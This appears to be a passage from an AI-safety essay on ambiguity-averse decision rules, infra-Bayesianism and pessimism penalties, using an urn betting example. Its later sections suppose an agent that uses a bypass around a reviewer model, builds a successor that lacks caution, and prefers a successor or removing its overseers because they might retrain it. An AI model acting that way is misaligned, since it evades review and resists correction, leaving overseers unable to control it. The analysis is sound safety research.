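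The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict attitudes to ambiguity by requiring the set of distributions to be rectangular, which means that it contains every combination of one member's probability for the news with another member's probabilities after the news. This requirement is closely related to the assumption in Iyengar's robust planning. According to Siniscalchi, Epstein and Schneider's approach has proved the most popular in applications.

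The urn's set is not rectangular. If all 60 unknown balls are yellow, "not yellow" has a probability of 1/3. If all 60 are black, red has a probability of 1/3 given "not yellow". Combining the two gives red a probability of 1/9, although the agent knows that it is 1/3. If the agent adds every such combination to its set, the probability of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1. Planning to bet on black is then worth nothing and planning to bet on red is worth 1/3, so the agent plans on red from the start and never reverses. To do this, it has to ignore the fact that exactly 30 of the balls are red.

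Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't exclude ordinary news just because it handles that news badly. The restriction is less troubling for an engineer, who can choose the agent's set. An agent that plans backwards with rectangular sets has no reason to restrict its own later choices. Cohen and Hutter's agent has no such guarantee, because it chooses its policy afresh at every step from a set that need not be rectangular.

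Siniscalchi prefers to give up dynamic consistency. The agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will carry out. On this view, the agent avoids the news about yellow because staying ignorant is the only way it can commit to black, not because it dislikes information. If it could hear the news and still commit to black, it would lose nothing by listening. Gul and Pesendorfer propose another rule in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (2018). Their agents' preferences do not change over time, but the agents may care about when they receive information.

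Infra-Bayesianism keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism. Vanessa Kosoy developed the theory with Alex Appel and discussed it in an interview (Filan, 2021). Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, published under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, presents it as a way to handle worlds that match none of an agent's hypotheses exactly. Each hypothesis can be a set of distributions that specifies some features of the world and leaves others open, and the agent prepares for the worst case. They now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as an introduction.

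When an infra-Bayesian agent learns something, it also keeps track of what its plan would have earned if events had gone differently. In the urn example, it remembers after "not yellow" that yellow would have paid 1. It therefore scores each bet by

min over P of [P(color it bets on) + P(yellow)]

which is 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, exactly as before the draw. The agent sticks to black and has no reason to avoid the news. Without the prize for yellow, the same rule gives 0 for black and 1/3 for red. A payment that can no longer happen thus changes the choice, which is close to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about past spending. For a designer who wants an agent to follow a cautious plan, this may be an acceptable price.

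### Why a pessimist would not choose to become bolder

Wanting to bind itself to a plan does not give an agent a reason to stop being pessimistic. Following a new decision rule would amount to carrying out some plan. If the agent has already compared all the plans and can commit to the one with the highest worst-case value, changing its rule cannot improve that value.

Suppose a maxmin agent could become an expected-utility maximizer that believes 40 of the 90 balls are black. Offered a choice between red and black, the new agent would bet on black. The old agent values that bet at zero and a bet on red at 1/3, so it would refuse to change. In the example with the prize for yellow, the new agent would also bet on black, but there the original plan requires that bet. The old agent would therefore accept the change if it had no other way to commit and expected no other decisions. The agent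 thus risks permanently replacing its decision rule to solve one local problem.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that considers building a successor. If it takes the earlier reviewer model into account and expects its successor to use the bypass, it would value the successor at no more than 0.10, compared with 0.65 for continuing to make the fix itself. Cohen and Hutter's result that causing unprecedented events is not useful to their agent also applies to launching a new kind of successor, if a simple enough program can recognize the launch.

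This protection depends on what the agent can predict. If all its plausible models predict that the successor will do the same work slightly better, at a value of 0.75, the agent will build it. The successor's lack of caution might show only in a situation that none of those models covers. The protection is also weaker for an agent that routinely helps to train other AI models, because it has seen many launches go well and a missing uncertainty penalty may be one setting among hundreds.

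A pessimistic agent could even favor a successor because its own future looks uncertain. If its overseers might retrain the agent, a successor that seems certain to earn a moderate reward could be the better choice under maxmin, as removing the overseers was in the earlier example.

### Whether developers would keep the penalty

Developers can remove pessimism far more easily than the agent can, and they have an ordinary reason to. Nakamoto and colleagues regard pessimism as crucial for learning from fixed records, but note that keeping it, or similar constraints, during fine-tuning slows improvement or causes unlearning. They designed Cal-QL so that developers could use standard fine-tuning after learning from the records. This is good engineering for a robot task, but the same step could remove the brake on novel actions just as an agent begins to try them.

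A developer may also bear only part of the harm. In the earlier break-even example, refusing new actions was better overall when more than about 2% of them were harmful. If the developer suffers only a tenth of each loss, refusing is better for the developer only when more than about 17% are harmful. Between those two figures, the penalty is better overall, but the developer would gain by removing it.

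Tuning can remove the penalty without anyone intending it. Developers usually try several settings and keep the one that scores best. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.5 makes the permitted fix and earns a proxy reward of 0.70, while one with λ = 0 uses the bypass and earns 0.80. If the developers compare settings by proxy reward, they will choose λ = 0 and record an improvement. To avoid this, they need a better measure, such as careful human review of each agent's work. Review may be too expensive to supply a reward for every training step, but choosing among a few values of λ requires reviewing only a small sample.
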